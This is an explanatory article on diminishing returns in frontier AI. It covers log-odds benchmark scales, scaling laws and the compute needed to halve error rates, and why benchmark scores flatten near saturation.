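# Diminishing Returns in Frontier AI: Why Going from 80 to 90 Percent Costs Far More Than the Gains Before It

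## What diminishing returns means for an AI model

In economics, diminishing returns means that each further unit of input adds less output than the one before. A farmer who keeps adding fertiliser to the same field, for example, gets a smaller extra harvest from each sack. In artificial intelligence (AI), the main input is computing power, along with the money, data and research time that go with it, and the output is how well a model does its tasks. Developers have increased that input enormously since 2020, and their models have improved a great deal. Commentators disagree about whether the improvements are now running out. Much of the disagreement is over what the term means, because it can describe several different curves, and one can flatten while another keeps climbing.

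### Models and how developers make them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the field for most of 2023 but would rank far behind the leaders today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, uses "frontier AI" loosely, for particularly capable general-purpose AI. Laws need a more precise definition. California's SB 53 applies to foundation models (large models that suit many different uses) trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This threshold measures computation rather than capability, so an inefficiently trained model could cross it and still be mediocre.

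The operations in that definition are arithmetic operations, and the number used to train or run a model is called compute. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the developer gives the model problems, scores its answers or actions, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring ones become more likely. In mathematics and programming, software can often do the scoring. Inference is the computing done when somebody uses the finished model. Inference compute grows when a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and the extra reasoning often lets it solve harder problems.

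A developer who wants better results can spend on a bigger pretraining run, more reinforcement learning, or more compute per answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data, but the gains of 2025 came increasingly from training after pretraining and from compute used when the model runs. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

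### Why ten points are not a fixed quantity

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is MMLU, a collection of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right, and the error rate is the percentage it gets wrong.

A ten-point gain removes a larger share of a model's errors when its score is already high. On a test of 100 tasks, going from 50 to 60 percent cuts failures from 50 to 40, a fifth of the errors, while going from 80 to 90 percent cuts them from 20 to 10, which is half. Someone who has to find and repair every failure would have four fifths as much repair work after the first gain and half as much after the second. The research group Epoch AI compared GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 in raw percentage points, but cautioned that going from 90 to 95 percent is arguably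 harder, and more significant, than going from 50 to 55.

Log-odds are one way to measure the difference. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a model that scores 50 percent has odds of 1. At 60 percent the odds are 1.5, at 80 percent they are 4, and at 90 percent they are 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. Equal distances on this scale correspond to multiplying the odds by equal factors. Going from 50 to 60 percent multiplies the odds by 1.5, a distance of 0.41. Going from 80 to 90 percent multiplies them by 2.25, a distance of 0.81, which is twice as far for the same ten-point gain.

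| Step in score | Failures per 100 tasks | Share of errors removed | Odds | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60% | 50 to 40 | 20% | 1 to 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 60 to 70% | 40 to 30 | 25% | 1.5 to 2.3 | 0.44 |
| 70 to 80% | 30 to 20 | 33% | 2.3 to 4 | 0.54 |
| 80 to 90% | 20 to 10 | 50% | 4 to 9 | 0.81 |
| 90 to 99% | 10 to 1 | 90% | 9 to 99 | 2.40 |

There is a reason for preferring this scale beyond convenience. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to place models that had taken different tests on a single scale of capability. They assumed that

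score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α sets how steeply the score responds, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. With only one benchmark, one can set D to 0 and α to 1, and capability is then simply the log-odds of the score. Capabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to scores of 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent. Each unit of capability is the same size, yet the first adds 23 points and the last adds 7.

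This is a modelling choice with weaknesses. Random guessing on a four-option test earns about 25 percent, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100, so the true range is often narrower than the formula assumes. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress, describes log-odds as a natural scale for scores with a floor and a ceiling, but not the only correct one. It names probit, which measures distance along a bell curve, as another. The step from 80 to 90 percent is about 1.7 times as long as the step from 50 to 60 on the probit scale, and about 3.1 times as long if one counts halvings of the error rate. The factor of two therefore depends on the choice of log-odds, but the upper step is larger on all three scales.

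According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), many scores with a ceiling are closely related to a measure without one. A model's error rate cannot fall below zero, but the number of nines in its reliability (90 percent, 99 percent, 99.9 percent) can grow without limit. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the score by less than one point but adds one nine, the same gain in nines as going from 90 to 99. The paper argues that the right measure depends on what the user needs from the model, and that analysts often choose one without considering those needs.

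### Returns per dollar, per release and per year

The cost of improving an AI model can rise much faster than its performance. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) once projected that a billion-dollar version of an existing model would reach a pass rate of only about 80 percent, and that a trillion-dollar version, at a thousand times the cost, would reach only 90 percent. The reason lies in scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate compute to error. But when CSET published the projection, record pass rates were already above both figures because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models.

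CSET's projection and the record are compatible because they have different horizontal axes. The projection plots results against spending, with the method held fixed, while the record plots them against time and so includes every improvement made by each date. Most confusion about diminishing returns in AI comes from mixing up the two.

When the horizontal axis shows compute or money, the curve shows the gain from each additional dollar. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) uses the example of OpenAI's chart for o1, a 2024 reasoning model whose accuracy on hard school mathematics problems rises in a straight line as compute grows. The chart's compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute, and the straight line represents severely diminishing returns. *The Scaling Paradox* also estimates that GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and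 GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3.

On a chart with one point per release, the size of each step depends on how often companies release models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, and the jumps between leaders were smaller but more frequent. The newsletter Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* attributes the feeling that benchmark progress had slowed to frequent releases, which make each step small even where the overall trend remains strong.

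Progress per year reflects every source of improvement, including bigger budgets, cheaper chips, better training methods and cleverer use of the models. It can therefore hold steady while returns per dollar fall sharply.

Suppose a company trains one new model a year and tests each on the same benchmark. Each year its budget quadruples, and cheaper chips and better algorithms together make each dollar go 2.5 times as far, so effective compute (raw compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows tenfold. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in effective compute doubles the model's odds of solving a task.

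| Year | Spending on the model | Effective compute | Odds | Score | Gain in log-odds | Gain per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 1 | 1 | 50% | – | – |
| 1 | $40 million | 10 | 2 | 67% | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| 2 | $160 million | 100 | 4 | 80% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 3 | $640 million | 1,000 | 8 | 89% | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 4 | $2,560 million | 10,000 | 16 | 94% | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The log-odds rise by 0.69 every year, but the year-4 model costs 64 times as much as the year-1 model for the same improvement. If the company spreads the gain of year 3 over four releases, the scores go from 80 percent to roughly 83, 85, 87 and 89. A reviewer who looks at any one release sees a gain of about two points and may well conclude that the company has run out of ideas, even though its yearly pace hasn't changed.

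This steady pace depends on the company continuing to raise its budget. If it stopped, better chips and algorithms alone would add only 0.28 to the log-odds each year, about 40 percent of the earlier pace. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues more generally that diminishing returns mean a growing practical burden as well as a flatter curve, and that continued progress needs repeated efficiency gains to keep that burden manageable.

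Fogelson and colleagues write the same mechanism as a formula. If investment in training compute grows by a factor g_i each year, hardware efficiency by g_h, and algorithms and data by g_a, then effective compute after t years is (g_i × g_h × g_a)^t times its starting value. Forethought cites estimates from Epoch AI that the compute in leading training runs rose about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, so effective compute rose about twelvefold a year. Forethought also notes that such algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor, so the next gain still takes as large a multiplication of compute as before.

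The computer chip industry has shown this combination for decades. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, so progress looks steady when plotted against time. But Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The industry kept up the pace by hiring more researchers as the returns from each one fell steeply.

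The claim that "AI has hit diminishing returns" is too ambiguous to test as it stands. It could mean that a frontier model gains less from each additional unit of compute or money, that each new release improves less on the one before, or that the best available models improve less each year.

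## How much compute it takes to halve the error rate

With a few lines of algebra, a scaling law gives the amount of compute needed for any improvement, including the step from 80 to 90 percent, as long as the developer adds compute without changing its methods.

### From a scaling law to a cost

The simplest scaling law is

E = a·C^(−k),

where E is the error rate, C is compute, a is a constant that depends on the task and the method, and k is the exponent, which sets how fast the error falls. The exponent is usually a small fraction. If k is 0.1, ten times as much compute multiplies the error rate by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, which removes roughly a fifth of the errors. The next tenfold increase removes a fifth of the errors that remain. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with a slope of −k.

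Suppose a developer builds two models in the same way, the second with more compute. The law holds for both, so E1 = a·C1^(−k) and E2 = a·C2^(−k). Dividing the first equation by the second removes a and leaves E1/E2 = (C2/C1)^k. Raising both sides to the power 1/k gives the cost ratio:

C2/C1 = (E1/E2)^(1/k).

Going from 80 to 90 percent halves the error rate, which takes 2^(1/k) times the compute, where k is the scaling exponent. That is 16 times if k is 0.25, about 1,000 times if k is 0.1, and about a million times if k is 0.05. Halving k squares the multiplier, so a small mistake in measuring k can make the compute estimate wrong by a large factor.

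Under this law, each halving of the error rate requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Going from 90 to 95 percent therefore takes the same multiple of compute as going from 80 to 90. Ten-point gains require larger multiples as the score rises because each one removes a larger share of the remaining errors.

### Scaling laws for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the best-known early estimate for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They measured loss, the average error in predicting the next token, rather than the share of questions a model fails. With the best model size for each compute budget C, loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.050) across a hundred-million-fold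 range of compute. Ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 percent. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end, but they pointed out that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Text is partly unpredictable. No model can know for certain which name a novelist will choose for the next character, however much compute went into training it. Later scaling laws therefore add a constant for the error that no amount of compute removes, the irreducible term. In terms of error rates, with F as the floor,

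E = F + a·C^(−k),

and the cost ratio becomes

C2/C1 = ((E1 − F)/(E2 − F))^(1/k).

The floor hardly matters while the error is far above it, but it greatly increases the compute needed as the error gets close. For example, the exponent might be 0.25 and the floor 5 percent, perhaps because the test's answer key contains mistakes. Going from 80 to 90 percent then cuts the reducible part of the error from 15 points to 5, a factor of three, so it takes 3^4 = 81 times the compute, instead of 16 times without a floor. Going from 90 to 94 percent multiplies the compute by a further 625, compared with about 8 without a floor, and no amount of compute reaches 95 percent.

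Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used such a floor in what people now call the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained to test it:

L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss due to the unpredictability of text itself, the second is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade the second term against the third. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion.

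A formula's exponent depends heavily on whether the formula includes a floor, the loss that remains however much compute is used. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed published scaling laws and found that nearly all fits without a floor give an exponent of about 0.05. In the Chinchilla law, the reducible part of the loss falls with an exponent of about 0.154, but fitting the same data without a floor gives about 0.05. Halving the whole loss with an exponent of 0.05 would take about a million times the compute, while halving the reducible part with an exponent of 0.154 takes about 90 times. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to the whole loss or only the reducible part. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that Kaplan's team left the parameters that convert tokens into numbers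 out of its compute count, while Hoffmann's team included them.

Exponents for loss also don't carry over to benchmarks. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an older model that took the same compute to train. Chinchilla's loss was about 4 percent lower on one collection of Wikipedia text, but it made 19 percent fewer errors on the exam questions of MMLU. Chinchilla had trained on more text, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that this text may have included some of the Wikipedia test data. A small drop in loss can accompany a much larger drop in failed questions, so the million-fold figure doesn't apply to halving a benchmark's error rate.

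A fitted line may also be less reliable far beyond the runs used to fit it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the scaling law a local empirical model because different experiments produce different slopes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla law to small runs and found that its predictions got worse as the target runs grew larger. However, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how, shortly after training began, the company accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI had built its training system to behave predictably at different scales and used the same methodology throughout. Extrapolation over several orders of magnitude can evidently work under those conditions, but few outside analysts can reproduce them.

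### The ninth power in image recognition

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) directly estimated the relation between compute and benchmark error. They searched 1,058 research papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and the recognition of names in text for scores and the compute used to achieve them.

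Neural networks work well when they have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the data. Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows at least as the square of the number of examples. The typical error of an estimate shrinks, at best, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. In theory, then, halving the error takes at least four times the data and sixteen times the compute. If performance is one divided by the error, compute grows at least as the fourth power of performance.

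The measured relation was much steeper. For ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, Thompson and colleagues had usable figures for 51 models. The slope on logarithmic axes was −0.11, which means that compute grows as about the ninth power of performance. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from the 7th power to the 13.9th. Putting these powers into the cost ratio gives the following multiples of compute:

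| Step in score | Errors shrink by a factor of | 4th power (theory) | 7th power | 9th power (best estimate) | 13.9th power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60% | 1.25 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 22 |
| 60 to 70% | 1.33 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 13 | 55 |
| 70 to 80% | 1.5 | 5.1 | 17 | 38 | 280 |
| 80 to 90% | 2 | 16 | 128 | 512 | about 15,000 |

The clearest basis for the claim that going from 80 to 90 percent takes hundreds of times the compute is that compute rises with the ninth power of the factor by which the error rate falls. Going from 80 to 90 percent halves the error rate, which takes 512 times the compute, while going from 70 to 80 percent takes about 38 times. If a model that scores 50 percent cost $1,000 to train, one that scores 80 percent would cost about $3.8 million and one that scores 90 percent about $2 billion, so the last ten points would account for more than 99 percent of the final cost.

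The 512-fold estimate has weaknesses. Compute explained 43 percent of the variation in ImageNet performance, so other differences between the models mattered. The models came from many teams over several years, so the slope was not measured by scaling up a single method. The slope did not change when Thompson and colleagues tried to correct for the passage of time.

The ninth-power estimate uses the compute for a single pass through the network, because few papers reported the total for training. An estimate of training compute based on hardware and training time, available for only 13 ImageNet models, gives roughly the 14th power, which means halving the errors takes about 16,000 times the compute. For question answering, the same method gives a power of 7.7, or about 200 times the compute. For object detection, translation and name recognition, it gives powers of around 50, or about a quadrillion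 times the compute. Those last figures come from lines so nearly flat that a tiny change in slope changes the power by tens. They are better evidence that scores had barely improved with more compute than of how much compute halving the errors would take.

Thompson and colleagues then extended the trend lines to lower error rates. The best error rate on ImageNet at the time was 11.5 percent, and they estimated that cutting it to 5 percent would take about 100,000 times more compute and cost around $100 billion. They estimated that reaching 1 percent would cost $10^20, far more than the output of the world economy. A formula in which compute grows exponentially with performance fitted the data about as well, but it gave a cost of $10^19 for reaching 5 percent, 100 million times the first estimate. The projected cost therefore depends heavily on the choice of formula, even just outside the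 observed range.

### A trillion dollars for 90 percent

For language models, the closest source for the claim about 80 and 90 percent is the CSET projection, which Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, derived from a chart by OpenAI. The chart concerns HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions and software checks whether they work. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted how well it would do from models with up to 1,000 times less compute, using the formula

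−mean[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(−k).

Researchers have the model write many solutions to each problem and record the fraction that pass. They then take the natural logarithm of each fraction, average over the problems and reverse the sign. A perfect model would score 0. At high pass rates the result is close to an ordinary error rate. A pass rate of 90 percent on every problem gives 0.105, and 80 percent gives 0.223.

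Lohn converted the chart's compute axis to dollars by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, and converted the vertical axis to a probability of success by undoing the logarithm. In rounded figures, the curve starts at a pass rate of 65 percent for $10 million and reaches 75 percent for $100 million. Further up the curve, going from 80 to 90 percent multiplies the cost by a thousand.

A single power law does not produce that multiple of 1,000. The body of Lohn's report gives the first two points more exactly, as 64 and 74 percent. The negative logarithms of those pass rates are 0.446 and 0.301, a ratio of 1.48 for ten times the compute, so the exponent is log10(1.48), or about 0.17. From 80 to 90 percent, the negative logarithm falls by a factor of 2.12, which takes 2.12^(1/0.17), or roughly 80, times the compute. Rounding in the two pass rates could move that answer to between about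 55 and 130, but not to 1,000, which would require an exponent of 0.11.

| Training cost | Lohn's rounded pass rate | One power law through 64% and 74% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% | 64% |
| $100 million | 75% | 74% |
| $1 billion | 80% | 82% |
| $1 trillion | 90% | 94% |

The two columns never differ by more than four points, but they imply very different costs. On the single curve, a 90 percent pass rate costs about $47 billion instead of a trillion dollars. Returns diminish steeply in both versions, but the figure of 1,000 depends on a difference in the exponent that would be hard to see on a chart. The guess about GPT-4's training cost matters less, because it changes every dollar figure in the same proportion and doesn't affect the multiple.

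Converting the average logarithm back to a percentage also gives the geometric mean of the pass rates, which is lower than the ordinary average whenever the problems differ in difficulty. If a model solves one problem 98 percent of the time and another 50 percent of the time, its average pass rate is 74 percent, but the geometric mean is 70 percent. The formula becomes infinite if a model never solves a problem, so OpenAI applied it only to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once.

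The chart also covers only part of the benchmark. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and showed the third-easiest group, which contains 23 problems according to Lohn. The predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. GPT-4 scored 67.0 percent on all of HumanEval.

### The same step on other tests

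*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) provides a better-controlled check. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple ran 130 training experiments with one recipe, on models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted a simple power law to the negative logarithm of accuracy on twelve benchmarks. When they fitted it to the smaller runs, it predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute to within about two percentage points on average.

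They also fitted a version with separate exponents, α and β, for model size and data, like the Chinchilla law but without a floor. If a developer splits compute optimally between the two, the exponents combine into a single one, αβ/(α + β). For HumanEval, the exponents are 0.37 and 0.30, so the combined exponent is about 0.17, the same as for the curve through Lohn's two points. The table shows the results of this calculation for the six benchmarks on which guessing earns nothing.

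| Benchmark | Task | Combined exponent | Compute multiple for 80 to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 0.36 | 8 |
| TriviaQA | trivia questions | 0.21 | 38 |
| HumanEval | short Python functions | 0.17 | 90 |
| LAMBADA | last word of a passage | 0.16 | 110 |
| LBPP | programming problems | 0.13 | 300 |
| WebQS | factual questions | 0.12 | 530 |

With the same training recipe, going from 80 to 90 percent takes between 8 and more than 500 times the compute, depending on the test. "Hundreds of times the compute" is a fair description of some tests and far too high for others, so no single multiple applies to every test. These multiples are extrapolations, because most of the models scored well below 80 percent on the harder tests. The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. When Krajewski and colleagues instead estimated the maximum score from the data, they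 got 94.7 percent for LAMBADA and 100 percent for HumanEval. With the lower maximum, LAMBADA's last points would take more compute than the table shows.

### What happened to the forecasts

The HumanEval record had already overtaken Lohn's projection. On 6 November 2023 it was 94.4 percent, held by a system that adapted GPT-4 for programming. Reaching that score by scale alone would have cost over a quadrillion dollars according to Lohn's trend, or about $1.6 trillion according to the single power law.

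The same thing had happened a model generation earlier. GPT-3.5 scored 48.1 percent on HumanEval by itself, according to OpenAI, and 65.8 percent with a technique called CodeT. GPT-4 scored 67.0 percent without any such help. CodeT had therefore given GPT-3.5 nearly all of the improvement that GPT-4 would bring.

Training methods also improved. Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with the same amount of compute, but Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data, and it scored 67.6 percent on MMLU to Gopher's 60.0. Under a scaling law fitted to models like Gopher, that gain would have required more compute. A group of 73 human forecasters had predicted a best score of 63.4 percent for June 2023, which Chinchilla passed more than a year early. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in March 2023, probably through both more compute and better methods.

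The ImageNet forecast is harder to judge right or wrong because it was conditional. Thompson and colleagues argued that deep learning could not reach its targets along the current path, and that researchers would have to find much more efficient methods or accept stagnation. They did not expect anyone to spend $100 billion on classifying photographs. Their data suggested that three years of better algorithms helped roughly as much as a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, better algorithms alone would take 15 years to provide the 100,000-fold gain needed for a 5 percent error rate. Thompson and colleagues doubted that these gains applied fully to the most advanced systems, and if the gains were smaller there, it would take longer.

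Algorithmic progress that reduces the compute needed for every score by the same factor lowers the constant a in the formula but doesn't change the ratio of compute needed for one score to that needed for another. A better method can also change the exponent, and therefore the slope of the line, if its benefit depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses the switch from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's as a multiplier on compute, and for large runs that multiplier is itself approximately a power of compute.

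The choice of training data can matter more than either. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on general web text, leaving out the code and mathematics in their main mixture, the models stayed at chance level on programming and mathematics at every budget they tried. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that the exponent rises when a model gets several attempts at each problem and needs to succeed only once, so the same improvement in pass rate can take a smaller proportional increase in training compute if the user runs more attempts.

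## Why scores flatten near the top of a test

Top scores on a benchmark usually climb quickly and then slow down. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical life cycle in which the best models score below 50 percent when a test first appears, then improve until their scores level off, often at around 90 to 95 percent. Researchers then call the test saturated, meaning that top models score too high for it to separate them, and move on to a harder one.

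A score can level off because the remaining questions need skills that rarely come up in training, because they are the hardest questions on the test, or because their official answers are wrong. More training can help with rare skills and hard questions, but it can't correct errors in the answer key.

### Rare skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Some quanta are useful all the time and others almost never, and a well-trained model learns the most frequently used ones first. The frequencies follow a power law:

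p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1).

Here p_k is the share of predictions that need the k-th most common skill, and α is a positive number that sets how fast the shares fall as k increases. The term ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose a model has learned the n most common skills. Its average loss is a on predictions for which it has the right skill and b on the others. The share of predictions that need a missing skill is the sum of p_k for every k above n. An integral gives a good approximation to that sum, since the integral of x^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α. The loss is therefore

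L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α · ζ(α+1)).

Each new skill a model learns is useful less often than the one before, so the part of the loss that training can remove falls only as n^(−α), where n is the number of skills learned. Halving that part of the loss requires 2^(1/α) times as many skills.

For a small example, take a test on which every question needs exactly one skill, in these proportions, with α set to 0.5.

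| Skills learned | Score | How often a question needs the newest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 1 in 7 |
| 6 | 70% | 1 in 38 |
| 15 | 81% | 1 in 150 |
| 59 | 90% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 234 | 95% | 1 in 9,400 |
| 5,861 | 99% | 1 in 1.2 million |

The first two skills are enough for half the test, but going from 81 to 90 percent takes 44 more, which raises the total from 15 to 59. To convert skills into compute, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters and that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn each one. About four times as many skills then need about four times the parameters. The 59th skill is also about eight times rarer than the 15th, so the training data must be about eight times larger to include enough examples of it. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, reaching 90 percent takes about 32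 times as much compute as reaching 81 percent. The quantization model is thus one possible explanation for why error follows a power law.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task made of 500 small puzzles, whose frequencies they set to follow a power law. Their networks learned each puzzle rather suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly because it combined hundreds of sudden improvements that happened at different times. The experiment shows that the mechanism works on data designed to fit it.

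The evidence from real language is weaker. In Pythia, a family of openly available language models, loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083, after Michaud and colleagues excluded the largest model, which did not fit the curve. Under their theory, skill frequencies should then fall with a slope of about −1.08. They grouped 10,000 predictions by how similarly each one would change the model's parameters, treated each group as a skill, and measured a slope of −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but is only a weak test of it. Most individual predictions also improved gradually as models grew, which fits the theory only if a typical prediction draws on many skills. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

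Later work has found other problems. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory usually treats skills as independent, although many build on others, and that the groups it finds often don't match skills a person would recognise. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) don't use skills. They predict how loss falls with more data from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get further apart, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more context. Their formula has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched the results of models they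 trained on two collections of text. Researchers still use the quantization model, however. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, builds on it to work out how model size and the supply of unique data jointly limit what a model can learn.

If what a model has yet to learn comes up more and more rarely in its training data, each further gain takes more data, whether or not skills come in discrete units. But this theory concerns text in general, and the people who write a benchmark choose its questions. Scores on a test full of obscure topics will flatten much earlier than scores on one that samples everyday requests.

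### Hard questions

Scores would also flatten if every skill were equally common, as long as the questions differed in difficulty. Most tests have many questions of middling difficulty and only a few that are extremely hard. As a model improves, it gets through the crowded middle quickly, and after that each improvement brings only a few more questions within reach. The S-shaped formula that Ho and colleagues used describes this pattern:

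score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty))).

The number a, which sets how steep the curve is, is large when the questions are about equally hard and small when their difficulty varies widely. In the next table, a is 1, difficulty is 0, and ability grows by one unit a year.

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | – |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
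| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 98% | 3 |

Ability grows at the same pace throughout, but someone who saw only the scores from year 4 onwards would conclude that progress was collapsing. The slope of the curve is a × score × (1 − score). A small gain in ability therefore adds 36 percent as many points at a score of 90 percent as at 50 percent, and only 4 percent as many at 99 percent.

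GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, illustrates this with real scores. The best result that Epoch AI lists is 31 percent for June 2023 (GPT-4), 54 percent for June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 85 percent for June 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Guessing alone earns 25 percent. Rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, the scores rose by just under 2 in log-odds each year, although the raw gain grew from 23 points to 31. A third year at the same log-odds rate would have raised the score by only 12 points, to about 97 percent.

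The formula fits real results reasonably well. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and it explained an average of 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same curve. The formula's main weakness is that it describes each model by a single number. Claude models did better than it predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. The fit is also unreliable for new tests on which every model still does badly, because the bottom of an S-curve is as flat as the top, so low scores give little information about where the steep part begins.

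Near the top, the S-curve is almost the same as a power law. Once ability is well above difficulty, the error rate is approximately exp(−a(ability − difficulty)). If ability = c·ln(C), where C is compute, the error rate is proportional to C^(−ac), which is a power law with exponent ac. Rare skills and hard questions therefore produce nearly the same curve and can't be distinguished from a chart of scores against compute. Telling them apart requires looking at the individual questions that models fail.

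### Wrong answer keys

If 5 percent of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95 percent. A rise from 94 to 97 percent on such a test can't come entirely from better answers. To reach 97, the model has to match at least two out of every five wrong answers, either by luck or because the test and its answers were in its training data. Luck also affects the score on questions whose official answers are right, and on a 200-question test it can easily produce the six-question difference between 94 and 97 percent.

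Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, measured how many questions were faulty in what was then the most widely used exam for language models. Fourteen experts checked 5,700 questions, 100 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Allowing for subject size, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49 percent of all the questions were faulty, which puts the ceiling on scores at about 93.5 percent. In virology, 57 percent of the questions were faulty, most often because the official answer was wrong. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, scored 57 percent on all the virology questions but 93 percent on the sound ones, moving from 16th place to first. In law and formal logic, some models did as well or better on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues read this as possible evidence of memorisation, since a model that reasons correctly should disagree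 with a wrong answer.

Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up samples from fifteen older benchmarks by giving each question to several leading models and checking by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. This finds only some of the faulty questions, because the models may all agree with a bad answer. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions explained more than half of the models' apparent failures. On four of them, including the school mathematics test GSM8K, the share of faulty questions exceeded the error rate that developers reported for leading models, so those models must have matched some of the bad answers.

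On most of the tests, however, every model still made mistakes after the clean-up. In one question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen because there is no spoon, and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, could not tell that "it" was the coffee. Researchers who retired these tests as solved were therefore too quick to assume that the last few errors were all in the answer key. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may not make these particular mistakes.

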